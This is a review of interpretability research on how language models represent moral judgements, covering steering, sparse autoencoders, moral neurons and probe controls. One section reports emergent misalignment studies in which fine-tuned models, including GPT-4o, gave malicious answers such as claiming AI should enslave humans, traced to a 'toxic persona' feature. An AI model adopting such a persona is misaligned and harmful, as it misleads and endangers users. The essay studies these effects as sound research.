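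### Moral self-correction as a shift in activations

A model often gives a more acceptable answer when the user simply asks it to revise its last one. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a request works by moving activations along a moral direction. Six models completed sentence fragments, then revised their completions to be less toxic if the fragment was toxic and more toxic if it was not. The models also wrote what a character does next in a situation from Moral Stories, then revised the action to follow or break the relevant social norm.

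Telling the models to break the norm lowered the average moral score of their actions from 0.85 or more to below 0.09, according to a classifier trained on Moral Stories. The first round of detoxification produced nearly all of the improvement seen over repeated rounds.

The researchers then measured how the activations had moved:

shift = average activation over the revised answer − average activation over the first answer

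The similarity between this shift and a separately computed steering direction, based on toxic and non-toxic text or on moral and immoral actions, was far above chance. It was also higher than when the request was only to be more concise, and it persisted when the steering direction came from a different collection of texts, such as ETHICS.

The comparison gives limited evidence about the request, because the researchers measured the shift over finished answers. If the first answer is abusive and the revised one is polite, their average activations will differ along a direction that separates abusive text from polite text. This would happen even if a human editor had written the revision.

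Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. They added the average shift from 200 other prompts to the activations during a fresh attempt, without asking for a revision. For detoxification, this worked better than the written request in all six models, so adding such a shift can change what a model writes. But the published comparison uses the strongest effect found across many layers and strengths, while the written request had only two fixed wordings. Lee and colleagues also did not cancel the shift while leaving the request in place. If the revision then failed, that would be better evidence that the request normally works through this shift.

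Toxicity is also a doubtful proxy for morality. In the paper's example, the revision changes an answer's tone far more than the conduct it describes, yet the toxicity score from a classifier falls from 0.98 to 0.001. The first answer describes someone punching and kicking a victim. The revised version keeps the punch and adds that the victim is afraid.

### Steering between ethical theories

More recent work tries to control the kind of reason a model gives. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) finds one direction for whether a question is framed in terms of rules or consequences, and a second, orthogonal direction for whether the verdict permits or forbids. Steering the model along the framing direction changed its verdicts. In cases where the two framings pointed to opposite answers, steering corrected errors on the questions about rules without changing answers to the questions about consequences.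 A general tendency to say yes would not explain this difference. The paper interprets the result as sensitivity to a style of reasoning and doesn't claim that the model holds a moral theory.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, looked for places where the same attention heads feed separate groups of neurons for utilitarianism and deontology. They then blocked the signal from those heads to the neurons for the unwanted theory. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the utilitarian share on everyday dilemmas averaged 62% without intervention. Blocking deontology raised it to 84%, and blocking utilitarianism lowered it to 20%. A finer method let the user request a particular mixture, and a request for 50% gave 51%.

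This share is the model's relative probability of continuing "From a" with the start of "utilitarianism" or of "deontology". Yuan and colleagues chose the neurons by how closely their weights matched the model's output vectors for those words. Blocking these neurons could therefore change which label the model outputs without changing how it evaluates a case, although the paper also reports a human evaluation in support of the method. In Vicuna, another of the three models, pushing towards utilitarianism had the opposite of the intended effect, lowering the share from its default of 81% to 61%. The paper describes this as a milder response.

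Xu and Sun (2026) tested such claims more strictly in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built a Kantian direction and a utilitarian one, each from the difference in activations between a prompt that asks for that theory and a neutral prompt. Another language model then scored each steered answer on how well it applied both theories. If each direction is specific to its theory, the Kantian one should raise the Kantian score more than the utilitarian one does.

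In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, a written instruction to follow a moral theory moved that theory's score, relative to its rival's, by 0.75 to 1 point. In the main experiment, changing activations along the theory's direction instead of its rival's made a difference of less than 0.06 points, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. The two directions often produced the same answer word for word, a result that doesn't depend on how the answers were scored.

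The geometry explains why. Any two directions can be split into a shared part s and a part d that separates them:

Kantian = s + d
utilitarian = s − d

Suppose the part the two directions share, s, is (4, 0) and the part that distinguishes them, d, is (0, 1). The Kantian direction is then (4, 1) and the utilitarian one is (4, −1). Only 1/17 of each direction's squared length, about 6%, comes from d. In the real models, the figure was 5% to 8%. The shared part closely matched the effect of asking for an ethical theory without naming one. A researcher who tested only the Kantian direction, against no steering or a random push, could see the Kantian score rise and attribute the rise to Kantian ethics, when asking for any ethical theory would have the same effect.

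Pushing activations along the direction d alone worked somewhat better. At several times d's natural strength, this recovered between a quarter and two-fifths of the effect of an instruction, but stronger pushes damaged the answers. Directions for optimistic and pessimistic tone, built in the same way, moved answers in opposite ways, so the method can work. The evidence on ethics comes from only 32 situations, and two automated scorers agreed weakly on what counts as Kantian.

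Xu and Sun also tried patching, replacing the final token's activations at every layer of a neutral prompt with those from a prompt that requested one theory. The probabilities for the next word then matched those of a model that had received the request, but the full answer showed at most a tenth of the request's effect. As the model writes, its attention heads normally attend to the words of the instruction, which are missing from the patched run. This is a problem for any study that measures only the next word, as Liga and Yu's does, because the effect may fade before the model finishes its sentence.

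### Testing what a model uses unaided

Steering can also put a network into a state that it rarely or never reaches in ordinary use. If steering strongly along a "gravity" direction makes the model output "yes" about the doctor, the later layers can respond to that direction, but the model may normally produce that answer through a different mechanism.

Dasdan and colleagues propose a test that starts from a change in the model's answer caused by rewording the question rather than by editing activations. Suppose writing "physician" instead of "doctor" changes the answer from yes to no, and some medical features are more active with the new word. The researcher keeps "physician" in the question but sets those features back to the values they had with "doctor". If this restores the yes, and equally large changes to unrelated features don't, the rewording changed the answer through the medical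 features.

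## Moral neurons and sparse features

A researcher has to know which parts of a model's network respond to medical language before she can reset its medical features. A label such as "medical" or "moral" rarely fits an individual neuron well, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Why single neurons are hard to label

Dasdan and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both competitive sports and strategic competition. The neuron may activate when the model reads about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other, whether or not the model treats the case as moral.

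The usual explanation is that a network has to keep track of more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions. Imagine a layer with two neurons and three concepts:

threat = (1, 0)
secrecy = (0, 1)
promise = (0.6, 0.8)

The first neuron is active for threats and promises, and the second for secrecy and promises, so neither has a single meaning. These overlaps rarely cause confusion because most texts involve only a few of the concepts a model represents.

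### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the text at hand (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to make two things small at once:

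squared error of the reconstruction + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions instead keep only the few strongest features and set the rest to zero. Training uses no labels, so the features are whatever directions help to rebuild the activations using only a few at a time.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions above and receives the activation (1.2, 1.6). This equals both 2 × promise and 1.2 × threat + 1.6 × secrecy. The strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. If the activation came from the question about the doctor, which contains a threat and a secret, the autoencoder would identify the wrong features despite reconstructing the activation perfectly.

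Real dictionaries are much larger. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that describes 4,096 numbers with about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at each token.

Reconstructions are never exact, and the missing part may be the part that matters. Suppose two phrases have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the autoencoder rebuilds both as (10, 0). Each reconstruction is off by only about a tenth, but the difference between the phrases has vanished. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, measured this loss on pairs such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground":

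R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²

Here d is the real difference between the two activations and d̂ is the difference between the two reconstructions. A value of 1 means the autoencoder captures the whole difference. A value below 0 means the autoencoder does worse than treating the two phrases as identical. When the prompts ended in "is morally", the average was below 0 for 13 of the 14 autoencoders that Liga and colleagues examined. Without the word "morally", the average ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. They had trained 13 of the 14 themselves, mostly on small models, so better autoencoders might capture more. But a researcher who finds no feature that separates comforting from mocking can't conclude that the model fails to separate them.

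### How features get their descriptions

To name a feature or neuron, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

In Transluce, the platform that Dasdan and colleagues used, a language model proposes several descriptions of a neuron. A simulator then predicts from each description how active the neuron will be on various texts, and Transluce keeps the description whose predictions are closest to the neuron's actual activations. It also groups neurons with similar descriptions into clusters and gives each cluster a title, but it does not test these titles against the activations.

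The check has limits even for single neurons, because a description based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may not fit the weaker ones. A neuron might respond most to reports of murder trials and slightly to any mention of a decision. The description "murder trials" would fit its strongest responses well, but it would be misleading when the neuron is slightly active during a question about a friend's broken promise.

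### The moral neurons claim

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) looked for neurons that respond differently to moral and immoral statements. They wrote pairs of statements for six moral domains, the five moral foundations plus liberty. One pair on care contrasts "One should always come to the aid of a stranger in distress" with a statement that ignoring a stranger's suffering is acceptable.

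A neuron counted as moral if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55% to 60% of pairs and the difference in activation exceeded a minimum, typically 0.005. Neurons that met the same criteria for the immoral statements counted as immoral. GPT-4 then described what each neuron responded to, and the most predictive descriptions tended to name specific patterns, such as harm to vulnerable groups, rather than harm in general.

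The first filter is easy to pass. If there were 100 pairs, for example, a neuron that favoured one statement in each pair at random would reach 55% in one direction or the other about 37% of the time, and 60% about 6% of the time. In a network with 100,000 neurons, even the 60% threshold would let through thousands by chance, though the second filter would remove some of them.

The paired statements also differ in more than morality. In the example, the moral statement contains "should always" and its counterpart contains "acceptable", so a neuron that responds to the language of obligation would be mistaken for a moral neuron.

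To test whether the neurons affect what a model writes, Schacht and Lanquillon set them to zero and generated new responses. In some models, switching off the care neurons made answers to moral prompts less empathetic and more indifferent, and raising their activity sometimes had the opposite effect. The neurons for care, sanctity and liberty were the clearest, while the signals for loyalty and fairness were more diffuse.

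These results are better evidence than the selection, but they don't establish that the neurons are specifically moral. The main measure was a probe trained to tell moral text from neutral text. A lower score means the answer has become less moral in content or tone, not that it reaches a different verdict. Some of the sanctity neurons also responded to punctuation and sentence structure, and strongly suppressing them made the text less coherent. Part of the change in moral tone could therefore come from general damage. Suppressing the same number of random neurons for comparison would help measure this. Schacht and Lanquillon call the results preliminary.

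### An audit of 54 moral prompts

Dasdan and colleagues asked only which neurons are prominent when a model reads a moral problem and what those neurons' descriptions mention. They gave Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct 54 prompts. Seventeen were classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about the nature of ethics, and six were role-playing scenarios. The other 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which one person can die in place of five; 15 varied the mechanism for diverting the trolley, and 16 varied who the people were.

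For each prompt, Transluce listed active neurons, ranked by a normalised activation score. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description matched a fixed rule based on a list of words.

| | Trolley prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed neurons with an ethics label | about 5% | about 5% |
| Median position of the first such neuron | 3 | 9 |
| Its score as a share of the top score | about 0.69 | about 0.45 |

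Ethics-labelled neurons made up almost the same share of the list everywhere (5.1% to 5.7%), but they ranked nearer the top in the trolley prompts. There, about two of the ten highest-scoring neurons were ethics-labelled, roughly four times their share of the whole list. In 47 of the 54 prompts, their average score was slightly higher than that of the other listed neurons.

Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harm to identifiable people, more than moral vocabulary, may make these neurons rank highest. The comparison can't settle this, because the 31 trolley prompts are variations on one story. The same few neurons may rank highest each time for reasons specific to that story, such as how often trolleys appear in texts about ethics. Testing many different stories about concrete harm would be more informative than testing more versions of this one.

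Some other high-ranking neurons had descriptions that echoed the setting. When the researchers varied the switching mechanism, words for the mechanism appeared in the descriptions of leading neurons. They therefore proposed that surface vocabulary may select a family of features, which then shapes the answer. But a model has to represent the lever to understand the question, so activity related to levers is expected even if the lever doesn't affect the verdict.

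The researchers make no causal claim, because they observed the network's activations without changing them. A highly active neuron, like a concept that a probe can read, may have no effect on the verdict. The 5% share also doesn't show that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers, because the model might compare five deaths with one using neurons described as responding to numbers, injuries or choices, and the rule for ethics labels would not count any of these. The audit also used only one response per prompt. Of the 31 trolley responses, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it, and 11 gave no definite recommendation.

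### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, the largest study of this kind, combines directions, sparse features and steering. Chenxiao Yu and colleagues examined seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and the fine-tuned version of each. An earlier version of the study covered only two fine-tuned models, so it could not show what training on plain text had produced before fine-tuning.

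The researchers started with a published set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model wrote more in the same style until there were over 200 for each moral foundation. Another set described breaches of ordinary social norms. For each foundation, the researchers computed a direction at every layer as the difference in means between the moral scenes and the social-norm scenes. Length and emotional tone did not consistently separate the two kinds of scene, so these directions probably reflect more than general unpleasantness.

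They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. If the care direction means what its name suggests, posts about care should have higher projections on it than comparison posts do. For each model and foundation, they measured the separation at the layer where it was largest:

separation = distance between the two sets of projections / typical spread within a set

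The distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the projections in one set to make it match the other.

All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. Directions related to the foundations therefore exist before instruction and preference training. Fine-tuning increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 but reduced the separation for every foundation in Qwen2.5-7B.

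The separation is real but modest. The researchers also report the AUC, the chance that a random post about the foundation has a higher projection than a random comparison post. Guessing would give 0.5, and every combination exceeded 0.55. The median across base models was 0.61 for authority, the clearest foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the least clear. At that median, a filter based on the loyalty direction would rank a comparison post above a post about loyalty 44% of the time.

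Even these figures are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best layer on the same posts they used to measure the separation, and considered only layers where the posts were in the expected order. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the order was reversed in 33% of layers on average. Fine-tuning reduced this to 4%, which suggests it made the directions more consistent from layer to layer even where it didn't increase the separation.

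### Whether there are five foundations inside

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models represent several irreducible moral dimensions, and that this supports theories with several foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm. The distances between the foundations fit that conclusion poorly. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models (0.06 to 0.27 apart). Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although moral foundations theory groups it with care. Sanctity stood apart in 12, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. A rough division into care, sanctity and everything else would describe most of the models better than five separate foundations.

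Finding a separate direction for each moral category is weak evidence that a model divides morality into those categories, because scenes about cooking, football, weddings, taxes and gardening would also yield five directions. The researchers caution that their geometric results don't directly test the theory as an account of human psychology.

### What the sparse features respond to

Public sparse autoencoders were available for four of the models. At each layer they examined, the researchers computed the cosine between each feature's direction and the foundation's direction, and kept the ten features with the highest values.

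To describe these features, the researchers ran 50,000 web documents through the models and showed GPT-5.1 the passages that activated each feature most. They told it to describe the pattern neutrally first, and to assign a moral foundation only if the evidence was strong. Three psychology experts and two computer science students then checked these assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

Some of the results are convincing. One care feature responds to graphic accounts of suffering, and another responds to collective tragedies such as school shootings. Other features have little to do with morality, as these examples from two of the models show.

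| Assigned foundation | Description of the feature | Subject of a sample passage |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Extreme suffering and atrocity | Rabbits killed by maggots |
| Care | Healthy food with few calories | Losing weight |
| Authority | Assistants and their titles | An assistant professor |
| Authority | Polite answers in an expert tone | Tidying up clutter |
| Fairness | Quality of scientific studies | Screening adults for obesity |

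An assistant professor has a place in a hierarchy, but mentioning one does not appeal to respect for authority. The labels suggest that the care direction is partly about health and safety and the authority direction partly about institutions. No feature received a confident label for loyalty. The researchers attribute this to the number of documents they searched, though loyalty also had the weakest separation of the foundations.

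### Steering the questionnaire

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the activations at the final token while the model answered a later version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The model rates each item from 1 to 5, and its score is the average rating weighted by the probability it gives each number. They tried seven strengths, from −0.20 to +0.20 of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and fitted a straight line:

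change in score = k × strength

A test succeeded if k was positive and the line fitted closely, with an R² of at least 0.90. Tests succeeded for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, failing only for care and authority in the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B.

This is less demanding than it sounds. A success means only that at least one layer met the criteria, because the researchers tried every layer and chose the one with the steepest slope among those that passed. Small pushes to a smooth system usually produce nearly proportional changes, and a push in a random direction raises a given score about as often as it lowers it. In a model with dozens of layers, a random direction might well pass in at least one. The study does not report any steering tests that use random directions for comparison.

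The criteria also set no minimum size for the effect. The base version of Mistral-7B had a slope of 0.13, so the strongest push moved its score by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The fine-tuned version had a slope of 2.62, and the same push moved its score by about half a point.

In these tests, the researchers looked at the score for the foundation they were steering, so a direction that made a model rate everything higher would have passed for all five. Their further test, which used a questionnaire on general values, is better protected against this because they subtracted each model's average rating. They steered the models from authority towards care and checked whether concern for others rose and attachment to tradition and conformity fell. The changes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 comparisons (76%), though some comparisons overlap because two of the six outcomes are broader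 scores that include others on the list. Political self-description moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

Steering with sparse features usually had larger effects than steering with the original direction. The researchers added the directions of the ten features closest to a foundation, rescaled the sum to the length of the original direction, and repeated the test in four models. The score changed faster in 17 of 20 cases. They suggest that the features act on parts of the mechanism that averaging over many scenes obscures.

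The features may also disturb the network more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest negative push along the sum of features lowered the score on the MMLU exam questions by 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 points for the original direction. The other three models' scores fell little, so disruption is unlikely to explain every case. The chosen features also include some with barely moral descriptions. If adding a feature about dieting raises a care score, the score may reflect talk of health and protection.

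All of this evidence concerns ratings of general statements. People who score high on care can still disagree about whether a doctor should break a confidence, and steered models with similar scores may too. The study did not examine how steering affects written moral reasoning. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not fully measure side effects that would matter in use, such as changes in bias, toxicity or which requests a model refuses.

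### A feature behind broad misconduct

Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study a problem without knowing in advance which concept to look for. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) had reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with undisclosed security flaws, sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as declaring that AI should enslave humans.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning on incorrect advice in narrow areas such as health. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after this training, then steered with each feature that had become more active to see which changed the model's behaviour. The most influential feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called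 it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less frequent. Further training on a few hundred correct examples also restored ordinary behaviour.

This is stronger evidence than a shift in questionnaire scores, because the researchers changed what the model wrote in open conversation and did so in both directions. It suggests that the bad advice made a type of character more active, one the model had already learned from fiction and other texts. It doesn't suggest that the model has a separate component for telling right from wrong. The feature was one of several that contributed, and others were related to sarcasm.

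### Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so they should do something that a probe or a difference in means cannot. In 2025, several groups tested whether they do and got discouraging results.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers that used sparse features with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets, including under conditions that ought to favour sparse features, such as few training examples, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Sparse features did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a plain linear probe recognised unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than a probe restricted to a few sparse features, and said that it would give sparse autoencoders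 lower priority. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts, where a difference in means did best, or at steering, where a written instruction did best.

These results make sense for concepts that a researcher can name, because a probe learns from examples of that concept, while an autoencoder learns whatever helps it reconstruct activations in general. The autoencoder may split the concept among many features or fail to reconstruct it. In the autoencoders that Liga and colleagues examined, much of the difference between comforting and mocking was missing from the reconstruction.

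One of the main replies from defenders of the method comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They argue that earlier tests chose features by the texts that activate them, although some features respond to a concept without affecting what the model writes about it. When they instead chose features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples.

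The 17 out of 20 result for moral foundations is weaker support for this reply than it seems, because the methods compared were not independent. The researchers selected the features by their closeness to a difference in means, so they needed the labelled scenes first. They also did not compare either kind of steering with asking the model to care more about harm.

Peng, Movva and colleagues make the other reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They accept that sparse autoencoders perform poorly on concepts people can specify, but recommend them for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The toxic persona is a good example, since a researcher would have had to suspect that fictional villains were relevant before training a probe for them. The five moral foundations, by contrast, are known concepts, since psychologists named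 them long ago and anyone can collect examples.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether researchers need a learned dictionary. It reports that they can describe a model's computations as sparsely with its own neurons as with an autoencoder's features, if they select the neurons by their estimated effect on the output. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In another task, where the model had to name a state capital given a city in that state, small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step from the city to the state. Both tasks have a correct answer and a known intermediate step. For a moral question, nobody knows beforehand which steps the network should contain, so it is harder to tell whether the selected neurons capture the model's reasoning or only a part of it that is easy to recognise.

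## Checking whether an internal signal is moral

Researchers usually call a direction, neuron or feature moral because it separates moral text from other text, or because changing it changes the model's answer to a moral question, but a signal that has little to do with morality can do both.

A researcher collects sentences about murders and sentences about kind acts, then subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first. In this simplified network, one number in the activation rises with bodily injury and another with wrongdoing. The murders average (6, 2) and the kind acts (0, 0), so the direction is (6, 2):

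score = 6 × injury + 2 × wrongdoing

| Sentence | Injury | Wrongdoing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man stabs his neighbour | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| A woman brings her neighbour soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A surgeon cuts a patient open to remove a tumour | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| A banker empties a widow's account | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With a cutoff of 20, halfway between the two groups, the score separates all the murders from the kind acts. But it also groups the surgeon with the murderer and the banker with the woman who brought soup. The direction mostly represents injury, and the researcher could not have discovered this from her sentences, because injury and wrongdoing always occurred together in them. Steering might not reveal the mistake either, because the direction also partly represents wrongdoing, so adding it would probably make the model condemn more acts.

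### Random labels and random heads

One control is to train the probe on meaningless labels. An activation can hold thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on few examples can fit almost any labels. In a version that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, each word gets the same random label everywhere it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If the probe does as well on this task as on the moral one, its success on the moral task shows little about the model.

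A related check uses an untrained model. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) on OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developer published copies saved during training. On the untrained model, the probes averaged 51% accuracy, which is chance. On the copy saved after 5,000 training steps, they reached 97%, so the information came from what the model had learned. But the murder direction would pass both this control and the random-label control even if it tracked injury rather than wrongdoing, because random labels break the link with both and an untrained network represents neither.

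For causal claims, the equivalent control is to change random parts of the network by the same amount. Liga and colleagues did this in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used pairs of phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and patched one attention head at a time from the better phrase into the worse one to measure how far the model's answer moved towards approval. In each model, they picked the ten heads whose effects were most clearly larger on moral pairs than on neutral ones.

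They then tested these heads on 400 scenarios from ETHICS. Removing the ten heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the model's scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts. Removing ten random heads eliminated 1% to 3%, so the original ten clearly affect the answer.

A linear classifier could tell in 83% of cases whether a phrase concerned morality, prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, using what the ten chosen heads write to the residual stream. The same kind of classifier also reached 83% with ten heads picked at random, so the result is not evidence that the chosen heads are specialised.

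### Moral words and moral contexts

A probe may simply detect words such as "betrayed". Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, tested this with pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier given only which words occurred reached 86% accuracy. The probe averaged about 96%, so most of its accuracy required no understanding of context.

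The paper's second dataset is closer to the surgeon case. Each of its 200 pairs describes the same act in different circumstances. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. The word-only classifier scored 63% on this dataset, and the probe scored 86% at its best layer.

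The four types of pair vary the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the others. The probe still reached 85%, while the word-only classifier fell to 60%. He concludes that the model's activations reflect moral value in context.

The word-only classifier is a weak baseline in this test because it has no information about words it has never seen. A language model's vectors already place "humiliate" near "hurt", so a probe for unpleasant words could transfer from one type of pair to another without detecting anything moral. The pair about the loaf of bread is evidence against this explanation, because its better act contains the less pleasant word, "hungry", and accuracy was at least 80% on every type, including the one with that pair. A classifier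 that averaged ordinary word vectors would be a fairer comparison.

Another test, which Reblitz-Richardson leaves to future work, would be to reword the sentences. Translating them would be a stricter test. If a direction computed from English sentences also separated good acts from bad ones in Japanese, it could not depend on the English words. The Japanese evaluation dataset JETHICS could supply the sentences, but both of Reblitz-Richardson's papers and the study by Liga and colleagues used English.

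### Emotional tone

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the six foundation directions overlap. They do somewhat, with an average cosine of 0.26. To find out whether any six probes would overlap this much, he built six more in the same way for non-moral properties: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine for the non-moral probes was only 0.013.

In both sets, each sentence had its own matched neutral partner. When he instead compared six non-moral concepts with a single shared pool of 40 neutral statements, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, because all six directions pointed away from the same neutral sentences. Using a shared neutral pool can therefore make concepts appear to have a "common core" when they don't.

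The matched comparison is better, but it doesn't rule out emotional tone as the cause of the overlap. There is little reason to expect tense and topic to share a direction, whereas betrayal, cheating and cruelty could share one because they are all unpleasant. Six probes for storms, illnesses, lost luggage and other misfortunes might overlap as much as the moral ones do. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a control of this kind as the main one still missing.

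Liga and colleagues ran a similar test on their attention heads, using phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is judged, such as winning or losing a village raffle. When the prompt did not contain the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these phrases as on phrases about conduct. The heads seem to respond to things going well or badly for people, whether or not anyone has done wrong.

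*Value Entanglement* (2026) separates moral value from other kinds of value. It uses 68 sentences built from 17 acts, ranging from very immoral to very moral, and varies the grammar independently of the act. A second set adds morally irrelevant background objects that differ in price. If a model rates the same theft as less wrong when an expensive object is in the room, its moral rating partly depends on price. According to the paper's subtitle, such conflation occurs in some models.

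### Breaches of other norms

The main experiment by Liga and colleagues compared pairs of moral phrases with pairs that people judge by other standards. For example, forgetting the tent before a camping trip is imprudent, avoiding the host at a party is rude, hacking at a mansion's hedges is ugly, and trusting a surprising statistic is poor reasoning. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the other pairs 0.2.

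The researchers compared each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

share = size of this head's effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

A head can have a larger effect on a moral pair than on an etiquette pair without accounting for a larger share of the total effect. For example, if a head moves the answer by 0.4 on the moral pair and 0.1 on the etiquette pair, its effect is four times as large on the moral pair. If the effects of all the heads add up to 0.8 and 0.2, its share is one half in both cases.

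In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral prompts than on the original neutral ones, so 86% of the model's heads would count as moral by this comparison. The average effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral prompts. Replacing the neutral prompts with ones about other norms, in the same sentence form and with the same answer words, reduced the ratio to 1.03.

The models used largely the same heads to judge moral violations, such as theft, and breaches of other norms, such as rudeness. On the new phrases, the ratio of the ten heads' share for moral pairs to their share for other norms was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) when it ended in "is". Removing the heads also weakened the preference for the better version at least as much for other norms (28%) as for morality (23%).

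The result covers judgements that the models express in words such as "good" or "wrong". When the models chose between options labelled A and B, only about half of them were affected more by removing the heads than by removing any of the random sets. Some of the shared machinery may therefore help to produce words of praise and blame.

### The word "morally"

Sparse features did worse than the heads. Liga and colleagues found 91 features in Llama-3.2-1B that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, then swapped the last words of the prompts.

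| Content | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| Moral | typically | 0.007 |
| Neutral | the original neutral ending | 0.001 |
| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |

The features mostly detect the word "morally". Across 14 autoencoders, they were 70% to 99% as active for a non-moral phrase like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral one. They were hardly active when the sentence opened with "Morally speaking" instead. Searching for moral features with prompts that contain the word is likely to turn up features like these.

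### What remains after the controls

The models represent the difference between morality and other norms but make little use of it in their verdicts. After five example sentences, their completions of "is a matter of" matched the annotators' choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards. In eight smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed or altered the direction that carries this information. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, and the other preferences fell less or not at all.

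Four Llama models also had a few hundred neurons whose removal lowered moral preferences by 5% to 9% and left other preferences almost unchanged. To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers wrote 23 pairs of cases that differ only in who bears the consequence. In one pair, somebody drives off without fastening their child's seatbelt in the first case and their own in the second. The first is mainly immoral and the second mainly imprudent. Removing the neurons weakened both judgements about equally, so the neurons probably respond more to the danger than to the duty towards the child.

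A classifier trained on the earlier pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. The twins in each pair have nearly all their words in common, so topic and harm vocabulary can't explain this result.

### When competent people disagree

These experiments need cases with agreed labels. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators chose the intended version as better. That rule would exclude the case of the doctor who must choose between keeping a patient's secret and warning the patient's former partner. If 60 of 100 competent judges want the doctor to warn the partner, a probe that matches the majority label perfectly still gives an answer that the other 40 disagree with.

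In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) propose scoring five abilities: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons for their relevance, combining them into a judgement, and noticing when information is missing. Interpretability researchers could borrow the first of these. Judges who disagree about the doctor's case would mostly agree that both the threat and the promise of secrecy matter, so their labels for those considerations would be more reliable than those for the verdict.

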